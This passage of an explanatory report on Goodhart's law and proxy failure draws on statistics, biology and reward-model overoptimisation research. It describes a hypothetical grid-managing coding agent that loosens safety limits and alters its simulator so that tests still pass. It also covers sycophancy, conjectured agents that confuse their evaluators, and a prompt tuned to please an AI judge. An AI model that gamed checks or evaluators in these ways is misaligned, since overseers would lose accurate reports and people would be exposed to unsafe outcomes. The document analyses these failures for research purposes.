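None of these theorems covers a goal that differs from the measured outcome. A controller with enough capacity will hold a proxy exactly on target whether or not the proxy still tracks the goal, as in the earlier case of the candle beside the thermostat. The theorems also assume that the disturbances don't depend on how the controller works. That is true of the weather and a heater, but an agent who gains from a high score can look for cases that the score fails to distinguish.

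### How much must a safe proxy specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how much a designer would have to tell an extremely able agent to make a proxy safe. Their agent knows exactly how its actions affect the world and chooses whatever policy maximises the proxy. The proxy is *consequentialist*, meaning that it depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. The designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment.

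Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two uninformed agents. One knows nothing about the environment or the goal, like a robot with an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there. The other understands the environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward, and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They assume that the second agent does far more harm. A result is catastrophic if it is worse than a chosen threshold between the two agents' results.

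Their main theorem gives the least information about the goal that the proxy must contain to stay above the threshold on average:

bits needed ≥ (1/*a*) × KL(*v* ‖ *u*).

Here *v* is the threshold, and *u* is the average value that comes from maximising an arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. The KL term is the divergence between two yes-or-no variables with probabilities *v* and *u*. The attainability, *a*, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. If attainability differs between outcomes, *a* is the value for the easiest one.

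In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the standard deviation drops out of the formula. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer wants a safe result at least 90% of the time. Suppose also that the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the proxy's highest-ranked outcome has to be safe in about 90% of the groups. Raising the chance that a group's highest-ranked outcome is safe from 0.1% to 90% takes at least 8.5 bits per group, or 8.5 million bits in total.

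That is only about a megabyte. If each outcome had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being attainable, the designer would need about a terabyte. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent that runs a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. This overstates what the formula requires, because the designer only has to pick out some safe outcome, not describe it in full. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, that takes about ten bits. The bound also includes all the information about human preferences in the proxy, including whatever a reward model has learned from ordinary text.

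The most questionable assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one power cut is bad would then reveal nothing about another that lasts a second longer. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this problem and prove a second version of their result, in which outcomes fall into known groups and everything in a group has the same value. The bound then depends on how often the agent can reach some outcome in a given group. They argue that groups of similar outcomes will be nearly as hard to reach as single outcomes. But people's preferences may also follow broad distinctions, such as whether anyone dies. If a capable agent could reach any given group half the time, the bound in the example would fall to 17 bits.

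Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that manages a power grid. The proxy rewards fewer outages and passing scores in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but they argue that there are too many such tricks to list in advance. They suggest letting the agent ask questions and update the proxy as it works, but their theorems do not cover this approach.

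### Weak pressure and strong pressure

Less capable agents can do better than more capable ones. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' law for an agent that starts from the best uninformed policies and incurs a KL penalty for moving away from them. If some of those starting policies are in fact better than others, then some proxy, combined with some level of optimisation pressure, improves on the starting point, however few bits the designer can convey.

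The proof constructs such a proxy from a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. As pressure increases from zero, the expected value of the goal at first rises at a rate equal to

multiple × average variance of true value among the starting policies.

For example, if an agent is equally likely to choose either of two policies, worth 0.4 and 0.6, the variance in value is 0.01. With a multiple of 0.1, the goal initially rises by 0.001 per unit of pressure.

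The theorem guarantees some improvement, but it may be tiny. It also concerns a specially built proxy whose errors are unrelated to the goal, and it doesn't specify when a designer should stop. Developers often stop training early and then freeze the system's parameters, so a deployed system may not be maximising anything explicitly. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe.

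The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein compares the way progress toward a goal rises and then falls to *overfitting*, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data. Developers want accurate predictions on new data but have to train on the data they already have. At first, predictions on both improve, but later those on the training data keep improving while those on new data get worse. Sohl-Dickstein calls this kind of decline the strong version of Goodhart's law.

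One demonstration fits three models to the same ten points on a graph. The model with 4 parameters misses some of the points but follows their general trend. The one with 10 parameters passes through every point but swings wildly elsewhere. The one with 10,000 parameters also passes through every point but stays smooth in between. In this example, adding capacity makes the fit between the points worse at first, but the problem disappears when the model is much larger.

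This recovery is weak evidence that a much more capable agent would be safe. Many curves pass through the ten points, and the method used to fit the largest model happens to produce a smooth one. An agent that maximises a proxy won't necessarily settle on ordinary behaviour. More points would also help the 10-parameter model, but more data cannot fix a proxy that leaves out something people value. Sohl-Dickstein likewise warns against trying to fix institutions by making them better at pursuing the wrong goals.

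Developers usually limit overfitting by testing the model on separate data and stopping training when those results get worse. Like repeated correction, this method works for other proxies only if the controller keeps measuring the goal.

### When evaluation covers only part of the work

Wang and Huang bring limited evaluation and an optimising agent together by applying the multitask model to AI systems. The tasks are now the different qualities of a system's output, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Wang and Huang assume that the system behaves as if it gave each evaluated quality the weight

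λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*

and every other quality the weight (1 − λ)*w*. Here *w* is the quality's true importance, *r* is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. Dividing the system's weight by the true weight gives the *distortion index*.

Suppose users care equally about a chatbot's accuracy, its agreeableness and whether it mentions risks. The evaluation gives too much weight to agreeableness and none to mentioning risks. In the table, λ is 0.5 and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it.

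| Quality | True weight | Weight in evaluation | Distortion index | Best share of effort | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 33% | 31% |
| Agreeableness | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 33% | 62% |
| Mention of risks | 1 | None | 0.5 | 33% | 7% |

The answers are worth 7% less than they would be with an even split. Wang and Huang prove that, in this model, qualities outside the evaluation never get more effort than they should and performance on the goal is always worse than it could be. They recommend calculating the index before release, because developers can measure how a reward model's score responds to each quality. In this example, the index would show developers a risk of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy.

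They also state that a quality gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1. In the table, however, accuracy has an index of 1.05 and still gets too little effort, because agreeableness attracts so much. The actual threshold depends on all the indices together, and here it is about 1.10.

Wang and Huang present their axioms as undeniable. Four of them are that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation has fewer, that the agent responds to evaluation, and that its resources are finite. These four don't imply distortion without the formula for the agent's weights, which assumes that the evaluation ignores some qualities completely. For example, a single score that added up all the qualities with their true weights would have fewer dimensions than the output but would distort nothing. In their model, having no evaluation also distorts nothing, because all the agent's weights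 then shrink by the same factor.

They reply to a similar objection that a single overall score can steer the agent in only one direction. That is true, but if the score equals the goal, no other direction matters. In practice, such a score is difficult to build.

### Do tools outrun evaluation?

Many AI systems now use tools such as search engines and code editors. Wang and Huang quote Lin, a former lead of the Qwen language model team, who warns that better tools "enlarge the attack surface for spurious optimization". Wang and Huang's fifth axiom is that each tool adds at least one quality to check, and that a fixed fraction of tool pairs add another, such as whether the system uses one tool's output correctly in the next.

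If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality, 10 tools create 10 + 45 = 55 qualities, 100 tools create 5,050, and 1,000 tools create 500,500. A team that could evaluate 20 qualities per tool would cover all of them with 10 tools, about 40% with 100 and about 4% with 1,000. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

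The proof depends heavily on the fixed fraction. If each tool interacted with only ten others, 1,000 tools would have 5,000 interacting pairs, and the same team could evaluate all 6,000 qualities.

Wang and Huang also conclude that distortion grows as coverage falls, but they haven't proved this. Their earlier result shows only that partial coverage causes some distortion. The next table shows the loss of value for an output with ten equally important qualities, again with square roots and a λ of 0.5.

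| Qualities evaluated | Loss if each has an evaluation weight of 1 | Loss if they share a total weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 20.5% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 44.5% |

Narrow evaluation does serious harm when it concentrates the same total reward on fewer qualities. If the total reward shrinks along with the coverage, a very narrow evaluation has little influence on the agent, and the loss eventually falls. Wang and Huang propose testing their prediction by giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation omits, but they leave the experiment to future work.

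### Agents that weaken the evaluation

So far the agent has taken the evaluation as given. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will start to degrade the evaluation, for example by producing work that is harder to assess. They call this the Campbell regime, after Campbell's law, and the stage before it the Goodhart regime. They add that evaluation may get worse even if the agent isn't trying to degrade it, because more capable agents produce longer and more intricate work.

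An invented example shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose an agent earns √*e* points for spending *e* units of effort on real work, and 0.1 points for each unit it spends on confusing the evaluator. Real work is the better choice up to 25 units, after which another unit of it earns less than 0.1 points. An agent with 20 units of effort will therefore do only real work, but an agent with 45 will spend 20 of them on confusing the evaluator. If real work also adds √*e* to the true goal, and each unit spent on confusing the evaluator lowers that goal by 0.05, the agent with 45 units will achieve 4, whereas an agent with only 25 would achieve 5.

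Wang and Huang use the term *capability trap* for a range in which greater capability makes the outcome worse, and their second conjecture is that such a trap exists. They compare it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong. In their version, the agent's resources grow but its aims stay the same.

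They say they have proved neither conjecture. The threshold in the example exists because each unit of confusing the evaluator earns the same modest number of points. If *m* units earned 0.5√*m* points instead, the first small amounts would earn many points per unit, and the agent would spend a fifth of any budget on it. Weak agents would then do it too, so there would be no threshold.

The conjectures also need the agent to have a motive for weakening the evaluation, which the original model doesn't supply. In the formula for the agent's weights, a quality that drops out of the evaluation loses its reward, so weakening the evaluation can only lower the agent's total. The agent gains only if a confused evaluator gives higher marks, which is plausible because people may approve work they can't follow. A controller could remove this incentive by rejecting any work it couldn't check, but it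 would also reject some good work.

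## Is there one mechanism behind all the cases?

The explanations so far come from statistics, economics and control theory. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that most cases share one mechanism: whenever a controller rewards or selects agents by an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that tends to push the proxy away from the goal. They call any such divergence, however small, *proxy failure*. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 20 commentaries, and several commentators question how many cases the mechanism covers.

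### Why controllers need proxies

John and colleagues give three reasons why a controller can rarely work on the goal directly:

- Many goals are hard to observe. Hanoi could not count its rats continuously, and even a perfect count would not have told the city whom to pay.
- Nobody can foresee every consequence of every action an agent might take, as the designer of a perfect proxy would have to do.
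- A controller that chooses consistently must be able to rank its options, which amounts to placing them on a single scale.

Controllers end up with one number because they have to choose, but that number could rank the options exactly as the goal does. Only the limits on what controllers can observe and predict explain why it doesn't.

### Three kinds of cause

According to John and colleagues, the pressure arises under two conditions. First, the controller must reward, reinforce or select agents based on the proxy. John and colleagues call this feedback, though it need not be a loop like a thermostat's. Second, the system must be complex enough for the proxy and the goal to have partly separate causes.

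Their diagram sorts causes into those that raise only the goal, those that raise only the proxy, and those that raise both. The controller rewards the proxy, hoping to encourage actions that raise both. Agents instead tend to move towards actions that raise only the proxy, and may give up actions that raise only the goal.

Moldoveanu, one of the commentators, describes a salesperson who earns 10% commission on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15% on the second million and 20% on anything more. Selling $4 million evenly over a year earns $400,000. Arranging for every contract to close in one quarter earns $650,000, although the firm sells no more.

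John and colleagues suggest that actions that raise only the proxy often take agents less effort. The outcome depends heavily on this difference in effort, which the diagram leaves out. Suppose a history teacher has ten hours and spends five on essays, which raise only the goal, and five on facts, which also raise the exam score. An hour on facts adds 2 points to the goal. An hour on exam technique would add 3 points to the score and nothing to the goal. The school then starts to reward the score.

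| Goal points per hour of essays | Score points per hour of facts | Teacher's new choice | Score | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Ten hours of facts | 20 → 40 | 15 → 20 |
| 3 | 4 | Ten hours of facts | 20 → 40 | 25 → 20 |
| 3 | 2 | Ten hours of technique | 10 → 30 | 25 → 0 |

Both conditions hold in all three rows, and the same diagram describes them, but the goal rises in one case, falls a little in another and disappears in the third.

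John and colleagues also propose that the more complex a system is, the less likely it is that the best way to raise the proxy is also the best way to raise the goal. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this rigorously, though it is plausible. If an agent has *n* possible actions whose effects on proxy and goal are unrelated, the chance that the same action is best for both is only 1/*n*. But an action can raise the goal without being the best way to raise it. As in the earlier jointly normal model, a positive correlation can be enough to keep the goal rising with the proxy.

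### Failure without intention

The agents in this account need only have several ways of producing the proxy, some of which the controller's rewards or selection can make more common. They don't have to be people, or even conscious. Random variation will eventually produce a way that takes few resources, and selection will then preserve it.

Bartlett objects that this treats natural selection and deliberate choice as equivalent. A person can take a step that brings a benefit only later, whereas natural selection cannot favour a trait for its future usefulness. This difference is real and suggests that people will find some loopholes that would not evolve. But it doesn't undermine the argument, which requires only that some loopholes bring an immediate advantage.

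### Addiction

The brain cannot work out how every possible action will affect a person's wellbeing, so it relies partly on dopamine, a chemical signal that strengthens the connections behind actions that led to unexpected rewards. John and colleagues treat wellbeing as the goal and dopamine as the proxy. The agents are the brain's representations of possible actions, which compete for attention and time, and the controller is the brain circuit that sets priorities among them.

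Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, without the benefits that normally accompany it, and so strengthen the brain connections that drive drug-taking. Repeated use also makes the brain less sensitive to dopamine, so the person needs larger doses and places less value on everything else.

Both conditions hold here, and no part of the brain is trying to cheat. This is partly ordinary causal failure, since a drug acts on the dopamine signal much as a candle acts on a thermostat's sensor. The thesis also explains that the behaviour becomes more frequent because each dose reinforces the action that produced it.

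The goal is harder to identify in addiction. John and colleagues note that the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy took addicts' behaviour to show what they prefer, in which case nothing has failed. Ainslie suggests distinguishing addiction by its timing, because an addictive preference is temporary and a goal is whatever outlasts it. By this test, someone who resolves every morning to stop drinking but gives in every evening has the goal of stopping. But the test would find no failure in a drinker who never wanted to stop, however ill they became.

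Artificial sweeteners raise the same problem. Aspartame is about 200 times as sweet as sugar, so sweetness stops being a guide to calories. This defeats the function taste receptors evolved for, but it is what a dieter wants. John and colleagues call this *proxy appropriation* and accept that any claim of failure depends on whose goal counts.

### Signals to mates and mothers

In many birds and fish, females prefer redder males. The colour comes from carotenoid pigments, which biologists often regard as a reliable sign of health. But some male fish make a different red pigment that may take fewer resources to make, and some male birds have feather structures that strengthen the colour without extra pigment. Females cannot always tell the difference. Some males can therefore raise the proxy, redness, without extra carotenoids, though redder males may still be healthier on average.

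Embryos provide another example. In primates and horses, mothers seem to have used luteinizing hormone in early pregnancy as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved chorionic gonadotropin, a hormone that mimics it. Mothers came to require more of the signal, and embryos came to produce enormous amounts in a longer-lasting form. John and colleagues, who infer this history from traces in the animals' genomes, call this kind of arms race a *proxy treadmill*.

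The biologist Nonacs disputes two of their other examples. One is the peacock's tail, which may spread because peahens like it, even if it makes males less healthy. Nonacs replies that a peahen's evolutionary goal is to have many grandchildren. If large tails attract mates, a male with a large tail will give her attractive sons, so the tail is an accurate proxy for that goal. This is convincing because natural selection favours descendants rather than health.

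The other example is from marsupials, where an observer once counted 18 newborn Virginia opossums racing for 13 teats. John and colleagues think mothers use the race to screen for healthy infants, and that infants have responded by developing strong forearms at the expense of the rest of the body. Nonacs argues that an infant gains nothing from winning a teat if it dies before reproducing, so infant and mother have essentially the same goal.

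That doesn't follow. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the 18 infants inherit a gene for stronger forearms. The gene guarantees them a teat but cuts the chance that an infant with a teat survives to adulthood from 50% to 40%. All nine carriers get a teat, and on average 3.6 of them survive. The other nine share the four remaining teats, and 2 survive. Without the gene, 6.5 of the 18 would survive, or 3.25 of any nine. Carriers do better than that, so the gene spreads, even though it reduces the mother's surviving offspring from 6.5 to 5.6. Nonacs is right that survival limits how far infants can go, but the mother's proxy can still fail within that limit.

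### What holds failure back

John and colleagues don't claim that proxies always fail, because several things can counteract the pressure.

Competition can act on the controller itself. Suppose a firm rewards its sales staff for the number of phone calls they make, so they keep calls too short to sell anything. If profits fall far enough, managers will change the measure or the firm will go bankrupt. John and colleagues contrast this with an apocryphal Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy nails when its target was the number of nails, and one immense nail when its target was their weight.

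Competition protects only the goal on which the controller's survival depends. Kapeller and colleagues point out that academic publishers make profit margins of 20 to 40%, partly because they don't pay researchers to write or review papers. Their profits are therefore poor evidence of their value to science. Some controllers survive without reaching their stated goals. Fernández-Dols observes that churches have lasted for thousands of years, although religious observance doesn't guarantee sanctity.

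Some signals are hard to fake because they have a direct causal link to the goal. Others may stay reliable because they are a greater burden on weaker individuals. Suppose a male of quality *q* gains 1 unit of benefit for each unit of redness, but redness *r* also reduces his total benefit by *r*²/(2*q*). His net benefit is greatest when *r* = *q*, so males of quality 10 and 20 have a redness of 10 and 20.

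If every male had a pigment that took half the resources to produce, the two males' redness would rise from 10 and 20 to 20 and 40. Females could still identify the better male by raising their standards. If only the weaker male had this pigment, both would have a redness of 20, and females could not use redness to tell which was better. Harris notes that models of costly signals often assume a fixed cost, and that even costly signals may inflate if selection also makes them easier to produce.

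Inflation can therefore leave a proxy informative, as it did when both males became redder. But inflation may be hard to stop even when it makes the proxy less informative. Princeton tried to end grade inflation on its own, but no other university followed, and students began to rank Princeton lower. It eventually gave up the policy. Grades also have a maximum, so once most students are near the top, further inflation removes the differences between their grades.

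### Proxies that are bad but not getting worse

John and colleagues describe a proxy that deteriorates because a controller uses it. Several commentators discuss proxies that mislead people without deteriorating.

The psychologist Burns compares proxies with *heuristics*, the rules of thumb that people use to simplify decisions. For example, people judge how common an event is by how easily they can recall one. This rule misleads them when newspapers cover rare events heavily, but it doesn't get worse each time they use it. Burns suggests this is because memory has no goals that conflict with good decisions. The remedy for a failing proxy may therefore be to bring the agents' goals closer to the controller's, rather than to find a better measure.

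But heuristics can become less reliable when other people gain from exploiting them. Robertson and colleagues describe how people pay special attention to threats, which normally helps keep them safe. Social media companies use attention as a proxy for what users want to see, so anyone who wants an audience has a reason to post threatening material. Attention then becomes a worse guide to real danger. Burns's explanation also cannot cover addiction, because the competing representations in that case have no goals.

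Sadri and Paknezhad criticise how drug discovery uses binding affinity, a measure of how strongly a molecule attaches to a chosen protein. Researchers once used it alongside observations of a molecule's effects on living things, but it later became the main basis for choosing candidates. Sadri and Paknezhad report that although this approach has dominated for decades, only 9.4% of approved small-molecule drugs came from it. Many of those drugs work partly through other mechanisms.

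The 9.4% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it is a share of successful drugs. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of candidates each approach tested. The case fits the two conditions, since researchers select molecules by a measure that has many causes unrelated to health. But molecules do not adapt to the test. Researchers came to rely too heavily on binding strength, even though a given strength is as good or bad a sign as it ever was.

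Fernández-Dols thinks the fault often lies with the goal. No measure could fully match an abstract goal such as justice or liberty, because people don't agree on exactly what it requires. In this report's notation, there would be no single quantity G from which M could diverge. This is a serious problem for claims about whole institutions but matters less for narrower goals. Fernández-Dols also applies the argument to Hanoi, where the French were trying to build an ideal France in the tropics. But the number of rats there was a definite quantity, even if nobody could count it.

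### The case for several mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant's four-type list implies that there are several mechanisms, and the earlier examples show how much they differ.

| Mechanism | Trigger | Effect on the goal | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected noise with thin tails | Choosing the top scorers | Keeps rising, but by less than the score | More accurate measurement |
| Extreme cases | Going beyond the familiar range | Often rises, then falls | Staying within the range, or collecting data outside it |
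| Broken causal link | Raising the proxy by a path that bypasses the goal | May not change | A trial that measures the goal |
| Response by agents | Agents learning the rule | Depends on what they do | Allowing for manipulation, or removing the reward for it |
| Neglect of unmeasured work | Rewarding only part of the work | Falls unless extra effort makes up for it | A broader measure or a weaker incentive |
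| Successful feedback | Correcting each deviation | Improves | None needed |

The right remedy depends on the mechanism. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces noise, but it only made the hypothetical school more confident in its mistaken forecast about homework. Weakening the incentive can protect essay teaching, but weakening selection would do harm where the only problem is thin-tailed noise that is independent of the goal. Someone who knew only that some pressure was pushing the proxy away from the goal could not tell which remedy to use.

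John and colleagues group the four types of failure into two pairs. They treat regressional and extremal failure as problems of inference, in which the relation between goal and proxy is fixed but the controller moves to a region where the proxy is less accurate. They treat causal and adversarial failure as problems of control, in which someone's actions change the relation. They argue that noise and curved relations also come from causes that affect proxy and goal unequally. Once a controller acts on a mistaken inference, the failure becomes causal too.

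This establishes a common structure, but the last step is doubtful. A university that admits an overrated applicant has acted on a mistaken inference, yet its test remains as good a guide to the next applicant. Cases where the relation between proxy and goal is fixed therefore still differ from cases where it changes, and the difference affects which remedy will work.

### Do noise and thermostats fit?

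Selected noise appears to meet both conditions. The controller selects by the score, and luck affects the score but not the goal. But John and colleagues also require that rewards or selection can influence how agents produce the proxy, and rewards cannot make anyone luckier.

Suppose a chain of schools copies the methods of its top-scoring schools every year. Those schools score 2 points above average, and 1 of those points comes from better teaching. If the other point is luck, copying transfers only the teaching, and the whole chain's score rises by 1 point. If the other point comes from exam technique, copying transfers that too, and the score rises by 2 points, 1 of them from better teaching. Ten years of copying both would raise the score by 20 points, 10 of them from better teaching.

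The pressure that John and colleagues describe exists only in the exam-technique case, where whatever raised the score persists and accumulates. Even there, performance on the goal keeps improving. A single round of selection on luck leads to disappointing results but doesn't make the proxy any worse.

A thermostat fits even less well. With an exact sensor, the proxy and the goal have no separate causes, and the heater gains nothing from a high reading. The correlation between fuel use and temperature disappears anyway, so the two conditions are not necessary for the collapse that Goodhart described. A candle beside the sensor adds a separate cause, but it doesn't burn more strongly as control gets tighter. Only the office tenant who puts ice beside the sensor fully meets both conditions, because the tenant adjusts the error in response to the landlord's setting.

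### Explanation or description?

The thesis explains a large group of cases where a controller repeatedly rewards or selects by a proxy and successful methods persist. Under these conditions, methods that raise only the proxy tend to accumulate, whether or not anybody intends to cheat. The group includes rat farming, drug-taking, embryonic hormones and the exam technique that spreads through the chain of schools.

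Elsewhere the thesis is mostly descriptive. Almost every proxy has some causes that it doesn't share with the goal, so requiring complexity excludes very little. The list of constraints also makes the thesis hard to refute, because any divergence can be attributed to the pressure and any lack of divergence to a constraint. John and colleagues acknowledge that existing formal models are specific to their own fields, and that it is unclear what a general one would look like.

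They make two comparative claims that researchers could test. The proxy should diverge more from the goal where agents have more at stake, and less where the controller itself faces competition. To test the second claim, a study could compare monopolies with firms that have many competitors, all using the same sales target, and check whether the staff's sales figures still predicted profit after several years.

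## Which mechanisms have been found in AI training?

Researchers who train language models can repeat a run with more or less optimisation pressure, measure how much they applied, and score the results with a second judge that took no part in the training. The Hanoi rat bounty allowed no such test, because nobody could rerun it at a different price per tail and nobody counted the live rats. Experiments on language models have repeatedly shown that performance on the true goal can rise and then fall as the proxy score improves. It is less clear which mechanism causes the fall, and recent models also fail in ways that the early experiments could not have detected.

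### The gold reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, because collecting enough human judgements was too expensive. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. A small model's score was the proxy, and the gold model's score was the goal.

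They pushed the proxy up by two methods. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured pressure by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, they calculated the divergence from *n* alone:

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Picking from 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats, and picking from 60,000 gives 10. Two curves fitted the gold scores well:

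- Best-of-n: gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (α − β ln *d*)

In the first curve, α is the slope at the start and β sets how sharply the curve bends down. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2.5, which takes picking from about 1,400 answers. Halving β doubles the height of the peak but moves it to about 200 billion answers. With best-of-n, a moderately better reward model can therefore delay the decline until the number of answers is impractically large.

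Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

Larger reward models produced higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's size. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

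The size of the language model mattered less than expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with. But the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This is weak evidence against the idea that more capable agents exploit a proxy more, because the experiment compared only two sizes and both models were primitive by today's standards.

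### Matching the curves to mechanisms

Gao and colleagues matched the terms of their curves to Manheim and Garrabrant's four types. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to *d*, but with a slope steeper than α, and they attributed the difference to regressional failure. They attributed most of the downward bend, β, to extremal failure, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. They expected causal failure to look like regressional failure in their data, and they thought the models were too weak for adversarial failure.

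Their case for extremal failure is mostly an argument by elimination. If the errors had been independent and thin-tailed, the gold score would have kept rising, but it fell. The fall could also have come from errors that are larger for worse answers, or from a boundary like the one Karwowski and colleagues describe. Heavy-tailed errors are another candidate, although Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them in two later reward models. None of the 2022 experiments separated these possibilities. β shrank as reward models grew, but this doesn't separate them either, because a larger reward model could be both less noisy and more reliable on unfamiliar answers.

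The word "noise" is also slightly misleading here, because the gold model's choices contained no randomness, so the errors came from whatever the smaller models had failed to learn. In an online discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, one of the researchers agreed that only a simple kind of regressional failure can be separated cleanly and called the rest "a bit blurry".

The curves can be used to predict the effect of repeated correction. If training covers the same total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score should be β*d* ln *k* higher than with a single stage. The second stage adds 0.69β*d*, the third 0.41β*d* and the fourth 0.29β*d*. Wolf and colleagues also found that most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, though they were not testing this formula.

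### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Some newer methods train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4 as the judge. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted GPT-4's judgements with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. But a parabola in *d*, the same shape as the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than either formula.

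Because judges often favour long answers, the researchers in the same work corrected the training objective for length. The decline remained and may have worsened, so length cannot have been the only flaw.

The 2022 experiment did not establish how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, selected the best of up to 8,192 answers, and recorded each proxy's peak, the highest average gold score it reached. The peak rose linearly with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. This relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and about 95% when random noise reversed a third of the gold model's choices. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in ln *M* fitted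 equally well, so it is more certain that the peak grows very slowly than that it follows the square root.

They also prove an upper limit for a simplified model:

gain in gold score ≤ σ × √(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is one half, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles the logarithm but raises the limit by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let *K* grow with ln(*pM*), because a smaller *K* leaves useful information in the data unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

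This theory explains the height of the peak but not the fall after it. In the simplified model, gold scores are independent draws from a bell curve, and the ideal proxy gives each answer its expected gold score given the comparisons. This is the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend. Optimising harder for such a proxy can never lower the expected gold score, which would level off instead. A fall therefore means the trained reward model is worse than this ideal, but it could be worse in many ways. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from fixed pools, so they have not yet tested their rule on a language model in training.

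### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can also improve a system by rewriting its prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every task. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares this with changing a model's weights and with selecting among its answers. The comparison builds on the "Proxy Compression Hypothesis" from the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). According to this hypothesis, evaluation compresses a complex goal into a simple signal, optimisation amplifies the signal's errors, and the system and its evaluator then adapt to each other. Wahi relies on published cases and calculations, and reports no new experiments with language models.

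The clearest case involving prompts comes from Wahi's earlier work on a system in commercial use. An automatic process revised the prompt, and the share of the system's explanations that satisfied an AI judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. This is a causal shortcut, because the wording raised the score without improving the work.

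Wahi argues that a proxy can already be badly wrong about ordinary answers, so distance from a model's starting behaviour does not explain every case of overoptimisation. The common explanation is that a proxy becomes less reliable as that distance grows. Wahi's example is a model with five possible answers, which at the start gives a worthless answer half the time and the best one, worth 0.9, 16% of the time. The example has two proxies, one that overrates two rare, poor answers and one that overrates the common worthless answer. The table applies best-of-n to Wahi's numbers.

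| Answers to pick from | Score, rare flaw | Goal, rare flaw | Score, common flaw | Goal, common flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |

The goal more than doubles before it falls when the flaw is rare, but falls immediately when the flaw is common. The rare-flaw proxy gives its best result 1.1 nats from the starting point, whereas with the common flaw, a model that always gave the worthless answer would be only 0.7 nats away. A limit on divergence that suited the rare-flaw proxy would therefore give no protection against the common flaw.

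However, a modest sample of the model's ordinary answers would be enough to catch the second proxy, because its score on those answers has a correlation of −0.43 with the goal, compared with 0.93 for the first proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking would also exclude the second proxy. Developers who check a proxy on ordinary answers will mostly be left with rare flaws, for which distance is often the right explanation.

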